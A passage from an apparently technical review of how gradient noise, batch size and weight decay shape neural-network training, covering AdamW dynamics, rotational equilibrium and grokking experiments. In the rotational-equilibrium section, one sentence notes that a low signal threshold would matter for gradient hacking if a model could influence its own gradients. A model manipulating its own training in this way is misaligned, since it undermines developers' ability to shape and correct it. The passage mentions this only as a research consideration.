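The low-noise runs still had some noise, because a batch of 512 is far from the full dataset. A bias that both batch sizes share would not appear in the comparison. The baseline also includes chance differences between runs. For example, one low-noise network may learn a certain behaviour while another doesn't. The result therefore means that the earlier noise added no measurable average difference beyond this variation.

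This result may seem to conflict with the modified loss, which Smith and colleagues derived for a single pass through the data. One possible reason is that the GPT-2 run was too short. It lasted 4,800 steps, while the drift along equally good solutions in the two-weight example took tens of thousands. Drift rates differ between models, so the comparison is rough, but a slow drift could matter in longer runs.

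### Entropic confinement

Noise can also keep a network from moving to another solution. Low-loss paths often connect networks that were trained separately, yet SGD rarely moves along them. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain this by changes in curvature. Consider a loss with one steep direction $x$ and one flat direction $y$:

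$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2$$

On the valley floor, where $x=0$, the loss is zero for every $y$. Noise of strength $T$, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, keeps $x$ fluctuating with variance $T/g(y)$. If $x$ settles much faster than $y$, the average force on $y$ is

$$-\tfrac12\,g'(y)\,\langle x^2\rangle=-\frac{T}{2}\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}$$

The parameters therefore drift towards smaller $g$, where the valley is wider, as though the floor had a height of $\tfrac{T}{2}\ln g(y)$. (The paper's formula omits the factor of one half, but this doesn't change the direction of the drift.) If the curvature rises between two points on the floor, noise creates a barrier between them even though the loss is flat.

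Di Carlo and colleagues looked for such barriers in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They connected pairs of trained networks by low-loss paths, using a path-finding algorithm, and found that curvature rose sharply away from both ends. They then started networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back onto the path after every 15 steps. The networks returned to the nearer end, although the loss there was slightly higher. Along the path, noise pushed them toward higher loss more strongly than the gradient pushed them toward lower loss. Smaller batches and higher learning rates sped up the return. When the networks were not moved back onto the path, they left it in other directions, so the experiment measures only the push along the path.

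In another experiment, networks shared the first part of their training and then saw the data in different orders. As the shared phase was lengthened, the loss barrier on the straight line between the final networks soon disappeared, but the rise in curvature persisted at longer shared phases. Di Carlo and colleagues infer that the loss determines which region the network is in early in training and that noise matters more later.

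These findings can be compatible with the golden path. Vyas and colleagues claim that the networks' outputs are similar, not their parameters, and networks in separate regions can compute nearly the same function, for example if they have the same neurons in a different order. The confinement experiments also used repeated data, so they don't directly test the single-pass result. Confinement could still affect behaviour if the regions contain different functions. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that confinement may keep networks away from solutions that overfit. If so, it could also keep a network that has learned an unintended solution from reaching a better one. The experiments here tested neither possibility.

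### Batch size in language-model training

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) pretrained a language model with 30 million active parameters on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. When they tuned the settings for each batch size, all four optimisers they tried did best with the smallest batches.

Earlier studies had found that small batches did worse with Adam, but many of them had kept $\beta_2$ fixed, so Adam's average of squared gradients covered far fewer tokens when batches were small. Marek and colleagues instead kept the span of this average constant in tokens. When the batch size changes from $B$ to $B^*$, their rule is

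$$\beta_2^*=\beta_2^{\,B^*/B}$$

so a value of 0.95 at a batch size of 512 becomes 0.9999 at a batch size of 1. When they applied the rule to an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, the difference disappeared. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, Adam with single-sequence batches matched AdamW with batches of 512. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters it did better, but there Marek and colleagues had not tuned the large-batch baseline.

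These results compare runs after equal numbers of tokens, not equal numbers of steps, so they are compatible with the single-pass result even though they appear to contradict it. Vyas and colleagues also found that small batches did better at equal token counts. Marek and colleagues suggest that small batches do well because they allow many small steps, whereas large batches require long steps that are harder to get right. Their study doesn't independently confirm the single-pass result, because the number of steps changed along with the noise.

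In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how large a batch can get before it harms training. They continued training two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, from saved checkpoints for 2 billion tokens at various batch sizes. They treated losses within 0.01 of each other as equal. The largest harmless batch was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, so the predictions of McCandlish and colleagues don't hold for these models.

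Merrill and colleagues also trained the smaller model on 608 billion tokens with batches of either 1,024 or 4,096 documents. The large-batch run reached a lower training loss (2.596 against 2.606) but predicted correct answers to test questions less well (1.057 bits per byte against 1.011). After another 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, the large-batch run had a loss of 2.551 against 2.549, and scored 1.019 bits per byte on the questions against 1.000. This is weak evidence that batch size can change what a model learns at nearly equal loss. They warn that such effects are hard to measure precisely. The large-batch run also took a quarter as many steps and used twice the learning rate.

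### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset, so the single-pass result doesn't cover it. Marek and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on mathematics problems for five epochs and found that a batch size of 1 worked at least as well as 16. They measured only mathematical performance, so models trained with the two batch sizes may still differ in other ways. The repeated-data runs of Vyas and colleagues give more reason to expect noise to matter in fine-tuning, at least if training continues until the model starts to memorise.

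Even if no prompt repeats, RL lies outside the single-pass setting because the policy generates its own training samples, whereas a language model in pretraining gets the same text whatever it has learned so far. If a few unlucky samples make a good action less likely, the policy samples that action less often and has fewer chances to correct the mistake. Two runs that differ only in noise can then train on increasingly different data, and reducing the noise later may not undo the difference. None of the experiments above tested this.

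### Similar test outputs and unusual inputs

A small average distance between two networks limits how often they can differ greatly on ordinary inputs. For example, if the average total variation distance is 0.02, the distance can exceed 0.5 on at most 4% of the predictions. But this limit applies only to inputs like those in the test data, and even there the networks can disagree completely in rare cases.

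The GPT-2 comparison used 32,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 66 million predictions. If one prediction in 100,000 involved an unusual situation, and two networks disagreed completely on all of these, the average distance would rise by only 0.00001. Even if one network's loss were higher by 10 on each of these predictions, its average loss would rise by only 0.0001, a hundredth of the difference that Merrill and colleagues ignored.

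Inputs that never occur in the test data don't affect these averages. In the red-door mazes, for example, the distance between the two policies can be zero. To find out whether noise affects which policy training produces, one would have to train many agents at each noise level and test them in mazes with doors of other colours.

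## What weight decay does to weights, step sizes and the final solution

Weight decay shrinks every weight at every step, including weights that no example affects, whereas gradient noise reaches a weight only through the examples that affect it. Developers implement weight decay in two ways, which are equivalent under plain SGD but not under Adam.

### An L2 penalty and decoupled decay

An L2 penalty adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient of each weight $\theta$, and the optimiser then processes the sum as a single gradient. Decoupled decay, which AdamW uses, subtracts $\eta\lambda\theta$ from the weight directly. Write $g$ for the loss gradient of one weight and $s$ for the recent typical size of its gradient, by which Adam divides. Without momentum, the two steps are

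$$\Delta\theta_{\text{L2}}=-\eta\,\frac{g+\lambda\theta}{s},\qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{AdamW}}=-\eta\,\frac{g}{s}-\eta\lambda\theta$$

Loshchilov and Hutter point out that in Adam, an L2 penalty shrinks a weight less if its gradients are usually large, whereas AdamW shrinks all weights by the same fraction. Adam divides the gradient of each weight $\theta_i$ by a number $s_i$. If these numbers stayed fixed, AdamW would take the same steps as Adam with the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i\theta_i^2$, which is stronger for weights with large gradients.

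An L2 penalty also contributes to $s$. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and clipping holds its loss gradient to a length of 1. The typical entry of that gradient is then at most about 0.00003. For a weight of 0.02 and $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty adds 0.002, about sixty times as much, so Adam's running averages would mostly reflect the penalty. *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay* (Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes, 2020) identifies this mixing as the main problem that decoupling solves. In its language and RL experiments, a well-tuned L2 penalty did as well as decoupled decay. Loshchilov and Hutter had found a 15% relative improvement in test error from decoupling on image datasets, but Bjorck and colleagues suspect that AdamW is popular because it is easier to tune.

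### The half-life of an unsupported weight

If a weight receives no gradient from the loss, AdamW multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. After $t$ steps a fraction $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ remains, so the weight halves in

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda}$$

steps. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1 this is about 23,000 steps. When the learning rate changes during training, the total shrinkage depends on $\lambda$ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

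Whether 23,000 steps is a long time depends on the length of the run. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) documents five pretraining setups that include the default decay of 0.1. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) uses the same decay with Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales the update of each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. The step counts in the first five rows below are calculated from the amount of text and the batch size.

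| Run, with a decay of 0.1 | Peak learning rate | Steps | Half-life at the peak rate | Share of an unsupported weight left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 design, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.00025 | 9,500 | 28,000 | 88% |
| Llama-2 design, 1 billion | 0.0002 | 19,000 | 35,000 | 81% |
| Llama-2 design, 4 billion | 0.00015 | 38,000 | 46,000 | 73% |
| OLMo-2 design, 1.5 billion, 30 billion tokens | 0.0004 | 14,000 | 17,000 | 73% |
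| OLMo-2 design, 1.5 billion, 210 billion tokens | 0.0004 | 100,000 | 17,000 | about 3% |
| Apte's Muon run, 0.93 billion | 0.0048 | 374,000 | 1,400 | practically none |

The 3% figure is based on a learning rate that falls only during the last 10–20% of the run. A weight that isn't needed for training keeps most of its initial value in the four shorter runs, because they end before decay can remove it, but it disappears in the longer runs.

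Weight decay removes even less during fine-tuning. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their smaller models at a learning rate of 0.00001. At that rate, a decay of 0.1 would take about 690,000 steps to halve a weight that has no gradient supporting it. Their longest fine-tuning run took fewer than 19,000 steps, which would shrink such a weight by about 1%.

### Where decay and the loss gradient balance

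A weight that the loss supports stops shrinking when the two pushes cancel. Under plain SGD this requires

$$-\langle g\rangle=\lambda\theta$$

where $\langle g\rangle$ is the average loss gradient. With a decay of 0.1, a weight of 0.02 needs an average gradient of size 0.002. Under AdamW the condition is

$$-\frac{\langle g\rangle}{s}=\lambda\theta$$

so the same weight needs an average gradient that is 0.2% of the typical gradient size, however small both are. For example, an average gradient of $10^{-8}$ with a typical size of $10^{-6}$ sustains a weight of 0.1 under AdamW. Under SGD with the same decay it sustains a weight of only $10^{-7}$.

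As a result, AdamW can shrink the weights of rare features much less than SGD does. In the one-parameter model, it replaces the resting value $a/(a+\lambda)$ by about $a/(a+\lambda s)$. A feature that appears in 1% of the examples has a curvature of 0.01. Its noise variance also falls a hundredfold, so the standard deviation $s$ falls only tenfold, to 0.1. Its weight therefore rests at about 0.5 under AdamW, compared with 0.09 under SGD. If the noise comes from elsewhere and $s$ stays near 1, AdamW gives 0.09 as well. A batch a hundred times larger would then cut $s$ to 0.1 and raise the resting value to 0.5, whereas under SGD the resting value doesn't depend on batch size.

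AdamW protects weak signals only within limits. The average gradient can't exceed the typical size by much, so a weight can't grow much beyond $1/\lambda$, which is 10 at the default decay. Adam also adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the denominator, so it no longer amplifies gradients far below that size.

Noise also keeps a weight from reaching zero. After AdamW's rescaling, the noise in a weight without any signal has a typical size of about 1. Each step multiplies the weight's variance by roughly $1-2\eta\lambda$ and adds about $\eta^2$, so its typical size settles at

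$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

or 0.039 at a learning rate of 0.0003. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derive this size for weights that move at random, and their experiments found that the predictions hold well in a variety of networks. Decay still erases the weight's starting value with the half-life above, but noise replaces what it erases. A signal outgrows this noise once the average gradient exceeds $\sqrt{\eta\lambda/2}$ of its typical size, here about 0.4%. Such a small signal is enough because AdamW's weights are in effect moving averages of past updates over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$, or 33,000, steps. This low threshold would matter for gradient hacking too, if a model could influence its own gradients.

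### Layers whose scale does not matter

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights that feed directly into such a layer by the same positive number leaves its output unchanged. Weight decay shrinks these weights together, so it has no direct effect on what the network computes, but it changes how far later steps turn the weight vector $w$. If $w$ is half as long, its gradient is twice as large, so an SGD step turns it through four times the angle. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its step turns $w$ through twice the angle. The effective learning rate is therefore proportional to $\eta/\|w\|^2$ under SGD and to $\eta/\|w\|$ under AdamW.

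The length of $w$ settles at a balance between two effects. Since rescaling $w$ doesn't change the loss, the gradient is always perpendicular to $w$. By Pythagoras, a step of plain SGD adds $\eta^2\|g\|^2$ to the squared length, while decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$. The two cancel when

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|w\|}=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}$$

and each step then turns $w$ by about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians. Under AdamW, a vector of $C$ weights settles at a length of $\sqrt{\eta C/(2\lambda)}$, which is again $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$ per weight. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual momentum setting, it turns by about 0.1 degrees per step.

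Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium. AdamW's turning rate doesn't depend on gradient size, so different layers and neurons turn at the same average speed. With an L2 penalty in Adam, the rate does depend on gradient size, and some neurons turn faster than others. Kosson and colleagues attribute part of AdamW's advantage to its more even turning speeds. They also obtained the benefits of decay by controlling the rotation directly.

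Stronger decay can make training more random in scale-invariant layers. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Training Dynamics of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Explained...?*, show that the equilibrium length of the weight vector under SGD is proportional to the fourth root of $\eta/\lambda$. Making the decay 16 times stronger halves this length and quadruples the effective learning rate. In their simplified noise model, the direction of the weights fluctuates like a gas whose temperature is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. In the one-parameter model, by contrast, decay narrowed the spread.

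The effective learning rate also explains why the timing of weight decay matters. Golatkar and colleagues found that image classifiers benefit about as much from decay during the first quarter of training as from decay throughout, and hardly at all from decay that starts later. Bjorck and colleagues observed that weights grow mostly at the start, so early decay keeps them small for the rest of the run. When they trained networks without decay and rescaled the weights after each epoch to the lengths seen with decay, accuracy was roughly the same as with decay.

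At equilibrium, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm is $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta}$, so it rises as the learning rate $\eta$ falls. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, uses this to explain why the gradient norm of a 120-million-parameter language model more than doubled late in training. Multiplying the weight decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak largely removed the increase and lowered the loss. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that the same kind of correction also kept norms stable and improved performance in another optimiser, Scion.

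Apte proposes the same rule for a different reason. Constant decay leaves the weight in the one-parameter model at $a/(a+\lambda)$ however long training lasts. Scaled decay fades faster than the learning rate, so under suitable schedules the weight approaches the objective's optimum. With scaled decay, Apte's 932-million-parameter model needed 264,000 steps to match the best validation loss that constant decay reached in 374,000. This gain supports the view that late decay opposes the training objective, but it could also come from a lower effective learning rate near the end, because scaled decay keeps the weights larger. Both runs used the same initial decay, so a smaller constant decay might have closed part of the gap.

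### Repeated data and a single pass

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay helps for different reasons depending on whether a network sees its data many times or only once.

Image classifiers trained with SGD on repeated data reached the same training loss and weight norm whether the initial learning rate was small or large, but those with large initial rates made fewer errors on new images. The penalised loss was also the same, so it can't explain the difference.

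D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by sustaining gradient noise. A classifier that labels every training image correctly can lower its loss further by enlarging its weights, which makes its predictions more confident. As the loss approaches zero, the noise disappears. Decay limits the growth of the weights, so at a high learning rate the loss stays well above zero and the noise persists. They conjecture that this noise pushes the network towards parameters where its outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights, as label noise does in the theorem by Blanc and colleagues. If they are right, ordinary data can have the effect of noisy labels, at least for such classifiers.

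D'Angelo and colleagues didn't prove the conjecture, but their measurements fit it. Settings with the same product $\eta\lambda$ gave similar test errors, and sensitivity fell steadily as the product rose. On the Tiny-ImageNet image dataset, test error was lowest at a product of about 0.005 and rose on either side.

In the single-pass case, GPT-2-small trained on web text for 50,000 steps had almost no gap between training and validation loss even without decay, so there was no overfitting for decay to prevent. Decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss. An L2 penalty also lowered it, so this benefit doesn't require decoupled weight decay.

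To test whether the effective learning rate was responsible, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate to match $\eta/\|w\|$ in the runs with decay. The whole loss curve then matched. With decay, the loss was higher at first because the larger effective steps added noise. It ended lower because these steps had made faster progress and the falling learning rate removed most of the noise. This may also be why a little decay lowered the test loss of Vyas and colleagues' single-pass image classifier.

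The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format standard for language models, the runs with a matched learning rate diverged. In another test, with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, every bfloat16 run without decay diverged, while decay kept training stable. D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small. Matching loss curves also does not show that the networks learned the same function.

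### Curvature and training stability

Full-batch gradient descent is unstable on a quadratic loss if the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, because each step then overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. In neural networks, the largest curvature usually rises during training until it hovers around this value, a state called the edge of stability. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ should lower the threshold only slightly, to $2/\eta-\lambda$.

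In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in fully connected networks. On a subset of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a learning rate of 0.02 and a decay of 0.02, the curvature settled at about 80 instead of 99.98. In convolutional networks, decay mainly damped the oscillations around the threshold. Decay slowed the rise in curvature in both kinds of network.

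The proposed explanation for the difference between the fully connected and convolutional networks is that weight decay shrinks all weights at once. If curvature grows with the size of the weights, this lowers curvature at every step. In the fully connected networks, the effect became strong enough to cancel the rise in curvature that the loss gradient causes, but in the convolutional networks it stayed too weak. Training remained at the edge of stability in both kinds of network, with oscillating curvature and temporary increases in loss, so a curvature well below $2/\eta$ doesn't show that training has become stable. These are small networks trained without gradient noise, and the results may not carry over to language models.

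### A bias towards low rank

Decay has a sharper effect when a network multiplies weights together. Suppose the model represents a feature as $w=uv$, with the loss $\tfrac{a}{2}(w-1)^2$ and an L2 penalty on $u$ and $v$. At a nonzero balance, $u=v$ and

$$a(1-w)=\lambda$$

so $w=1-\lambda/a$. If $a\le\lambda$, the only balance is at zero. With $\lambda=0.1$, a feature with $a=1$ settles at 0.90, almost the same as the 0.91 for a single parameter. A weak feature with $a=0.01$ disappears completely, whereas a single parameter would keep 0.09 of it. As with the sparse solutions that label noise favours, the penalty in effect acts on $|w|$, so it keeps pulling with constant strength as the feature shrinks.

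Likewise, an L2 penalty on two matrices acts on their product like a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. This sets weakly supported singular values to zero and so lowers the product's rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values. Transformers contain such products in their attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore argued that weight decay should lower the rank of attention matrices.

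Han and colleagues tested this in larger models trained with AdamW. In the OLMo-2 models, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the product of the query and key matrices, which sets the attention scores. The product of the value and projection matrices, which determines what information moves between tokens, stayed close to full rank. At the default decay of 0.1, both products were nearly full rank.

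AdamW's rescaling may partly explain the weaker effect. The gradient of $u$ contains the factor $v$, so under SGD the gradient that sustains a weak product vanishes as the product shrinks. AdamW divides this factor out. If the error in both gradients has a typical size of 1, the weak feature above settles near 0.01 under AdamW instead of zero. In real matrices, each entry contributes to many directions, so this calculation is only suggestive.

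### Decay during pretraining and performance after fine-tuning

Developers commonly choose the amount of weight decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss. Han and colleagues tested whether that amount is also best for a model that will be trained further. They pretrained models with different amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them on six collections of reasoning problems.

| Model | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
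| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 design, 0.5 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 1 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 4 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 30 billion tokens | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 210 billion tokens | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that minimised pretraining loss. In the fifth they were equal, but Han and colleagues tried only decays of 0, 0.1 and 1.0 in that case. For the longest run, increasing the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 raised validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and a decay of 1.0 raised it to 2.706. Both models still did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the model with the lowest loss, so the higher decay helped with the tasks developers would use the model for, even though it worked against the pretraining objective.

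The longest run has seven times as many steps as the OLMo-2 run, so a decay of 0.3 shrinks an unsupported weight far more by the end than a decay of 1.0 does in the OLMo-2 run. The lower optimum in the longest run therefore doesn't mean that less total shrinkage is best.

Han and colleagues call a model's ability to learn from further training its plasticity. In their experiments, higher weight decay made it easier for a linear classifier to identify a text's topic and sentiment from the model's activations, reduced overfitting to the pretraining text, and lowered the rank of the attention matrices. Any of these effects could help fine-tuning, but they occurred together, so the experiments don't show which one matters.

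The advantage also appeared on five language and common-sense tasks and in fine-tuning on safety instructions. If it holds for larger models, more weight decay in pretraining could make it easier to train a model towards its intended target afterwards. But the most adaptable models sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning. The study also tested only models of up to 4 billion parameters, and it used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, rather than RL.

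## How weight decay removes circuits that training does not need

A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. Weight decay can remove a circuit when another circuit does the same work with smaller weights, or when no training example uses it. Most of the evidence comes from small networks in which a circuit that computes a general rule replaces one that stores memorised training data.

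### Grokking in modular addition

In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data, then suddenly does well on both after much more training. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2021. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual value for language models. Every step used all the training pairs, so there was no gradient noise. After about 10,000 steps, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

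Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It represents each number as a set of angles, by computing the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ for five frequencies $w_k=2\pi k/113$. It then combines the angles of the two numbers and gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

All five cosines equal 1 at the correct answer, but some are smaller at a wrong answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed all other frequencies from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in its activations that carry the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

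Nanda and colleagues then measured the strength of this algorithm throughout training by computing the loss with only the five frequencies and the training loss without them. During the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it built the addition circuit and relied on it more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, a phase they call cleanup, the network lost what remained of the memorised solution, and the test loss dropped only then.

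The sum of squared weights fell while the circuit formed and fell sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both phases. Grokking took much longer with less decay, and these networks did not grok without decay or some other regularisation.

But the loss gradient also affected how long the memorised solution lasted. At these settings, decay alone halves a weight every 690 steps, so only 0.03% of it would remain after the 8,000 steps in which the addition circuit formed. The memorised solution was still strong enough then to spoil predictions on new pairs, so the loss gradient must have sustained it until the addition circuit contributed enough to correct predictions on the training pairs.

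### Why one circuit replaces another

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the replacement to a difference in efficiency between the circuits. A classifier computes a score called a logit for each possible answer, then converts the logits into probabilities. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. As in the image classifiers discussed earlier, the loss gradient keeps enlarging the weights even after the model gets every training answer right, while decay shrinks them. Moving strength from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one keeps the logits high and leaves less weight for decay to act on.

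For weight decay to produce grokking, the network must be able to solve the task either by memorising or by a general rule, and the general circuit must be both more efficient and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed circuits and learned strengths $g$ (general) and $m$ (memorising). Both circuits raise the correct logit on training examples, so the training loss depends only on $g+m$. On new examples, the memorising circuit raises a wrong logit.

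In a network with $\kappa$ layers of ReLU neurons and no bias terms, multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. A circuit of strength $g$ then needs a squared norm of $P_G^2\,g^{2/\kappa}$, where $P_G$ is its norm at strength 1, and likewise for $m$. If the two squared norms add up and $\kappa$ is below 2, the cheapest way to reach a given total $g+m$ is

$$\frac{g}{m}=\left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

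The simulation used $P_M=2$, $P_G=1$ and $\kappa=1.2$, and with these values the general circuit ends up eight times as strong as the memorising one. When $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the solution with the lowest weight-decay penalty uses only the more efficient circuit. This matches the earlier example of a feature stored as a product of two weights, where $\kappa=2$ and decay removed a weak feature completely.

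With these values, the simulation showed grokking, and the general circuit began to grow noticeably around step 2,500. When Varma and colleagues made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned equally fast, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

### A critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store something for each new example, so it should need a larger norm as the dataset grows, whereas a circuit that implements a general rule can handle new examples without any change. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay should favour memorisation below that size. The critical size should not depend on the strength of the decay, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

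One experiment tested whether memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, meaning that it needs a larger weight norm to produce the same logit. It compared networks that could only memorise, because their labels were random, with networks that relied almost entirely on a circuit for addition. The memorising networks needed a larger norm when the dataset was larger, while the others needed the same norm at every size. Efficiency also varied a lot between random starting weights.

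The theory also predicted that a network could lose a general solution, a change Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all pairs until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs dropped from 100% to nearly zero, and the drop came at almost the same subset size for every decay strength. Most of the nine other tasks they tried showed the same pattern. The addition circuit still gave correct answers on the whole subset, so the training objective put little pressure on the network to change it. Weight decay moved the network to a solution that fit the subset with smaller weights but failed on nearly all the other pairs.

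Near the critical size, the two circuits might also coexist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly ended with partial generalisation, or semi-grokking. One of the six reached 83% accuracy on new pairs. Other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before they generalised fully.

These are good tests because nobody had reported either behaviour before the theory predicted it, although semi-grokking was only one of the outcomes the theory allowed. But the critical size depends on where the network starts. Networks that started from the general solution kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a critical size is oversimplified, since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network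 finds. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a comparable threshold in the share of the task that the training data cover, for networks with about 12,000 parameters.

### How long the removal takes

If weight decay determines how quickly a network generalises, the delay before generalisation should be inversely proportional to the learning rate times the decay. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a result of this kind for training with very small steps and very weak decay $\lambda$. The parameters first move as they would without decay until they reach a set of equally good solutions. After a time of about $1/\lambda$, they drift along this set towards smaller norms. The proof does not show that smaller weights generalise better. It also excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because their weights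 grow without limit when there is no decay. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the same dependence for linear models with momentum and finds that the delay in modular addition follows it.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests decay strengths $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 5.0 on addition modulo 97, with ten runs at each strength and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001. If the loss gradient did not help maintain any of the weights, decay would multiply their squared norm by $e^{-2\eta\lambda t}$ over $t$ steps. The last column below shows how long the measured fall in the squared norm would take at that rate.

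| Decay | Runs that generalised | Steps from memorising to generalising | Steps if all weights shrank freely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | none | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,200 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| 5.0 | none | – | – |

The measured delays are within about 25% of those calculated for free shrinkage. At a decay of 0.01, the same calculation gives a delay of roughly 100,000 steps, so those runs may have ended too early. The runs at 2.0 and 5.0 failed because decay that strong also keeps the network from building the useful circuit.

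The time that free shrinkage would take is closer to a minimum than to a forecast. The networks of Nanda and colleagues took several times as long at the same learning rate and decay, perhaps because they had less data. The time to grok rises very steeply as the dataset gets smaller, and Varma and colleagues could not explain why.

With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, an unsupported weight falls to 37% of its value in $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or one decay period. In both studies, this period was 1,000 steps when the decay was 1.0, so the delays lasted between one and about ten periods. In language-model pretraining with an average learning rate of 0.00015 and a decay of 0.1, one period is about 67,000 steps, so a run of 100,000 steps covers about one and a half periods. Fine-tuning covers a tiny fraction of a period, so decay is unlikely to cause ungrokking there, even when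 the dataset is small. The loss gradient may still cause the network to memorise the fine-tuning data.

### Grokking without weight decay

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares networks of different depths, architectures and activation functions, and finds that weight decay has more influence than any of these on whether and when grokking occurs. But Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency account is incomplete, because other researchers have produced grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has its own bias towards efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to it.

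Rounding errors explain part of the apparent need for decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) that once a network gets every training answer right, the gradient mostly enlarges its logits without changing its answers. To turn logits into probabilities, the computer adds up their exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct logit leads the others by about 17, the other logits' exponentials are too small to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the gradient for the correct answer vanishes, and learning stops before the network has found the general rule.

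To prevent this, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks then grokked without weight decay on three standard tasks, including modular addition, while their weight norms rose substantially. In another test, they removed the part of the gradient that only enlarges the logits, and networks generalised without the long delay.

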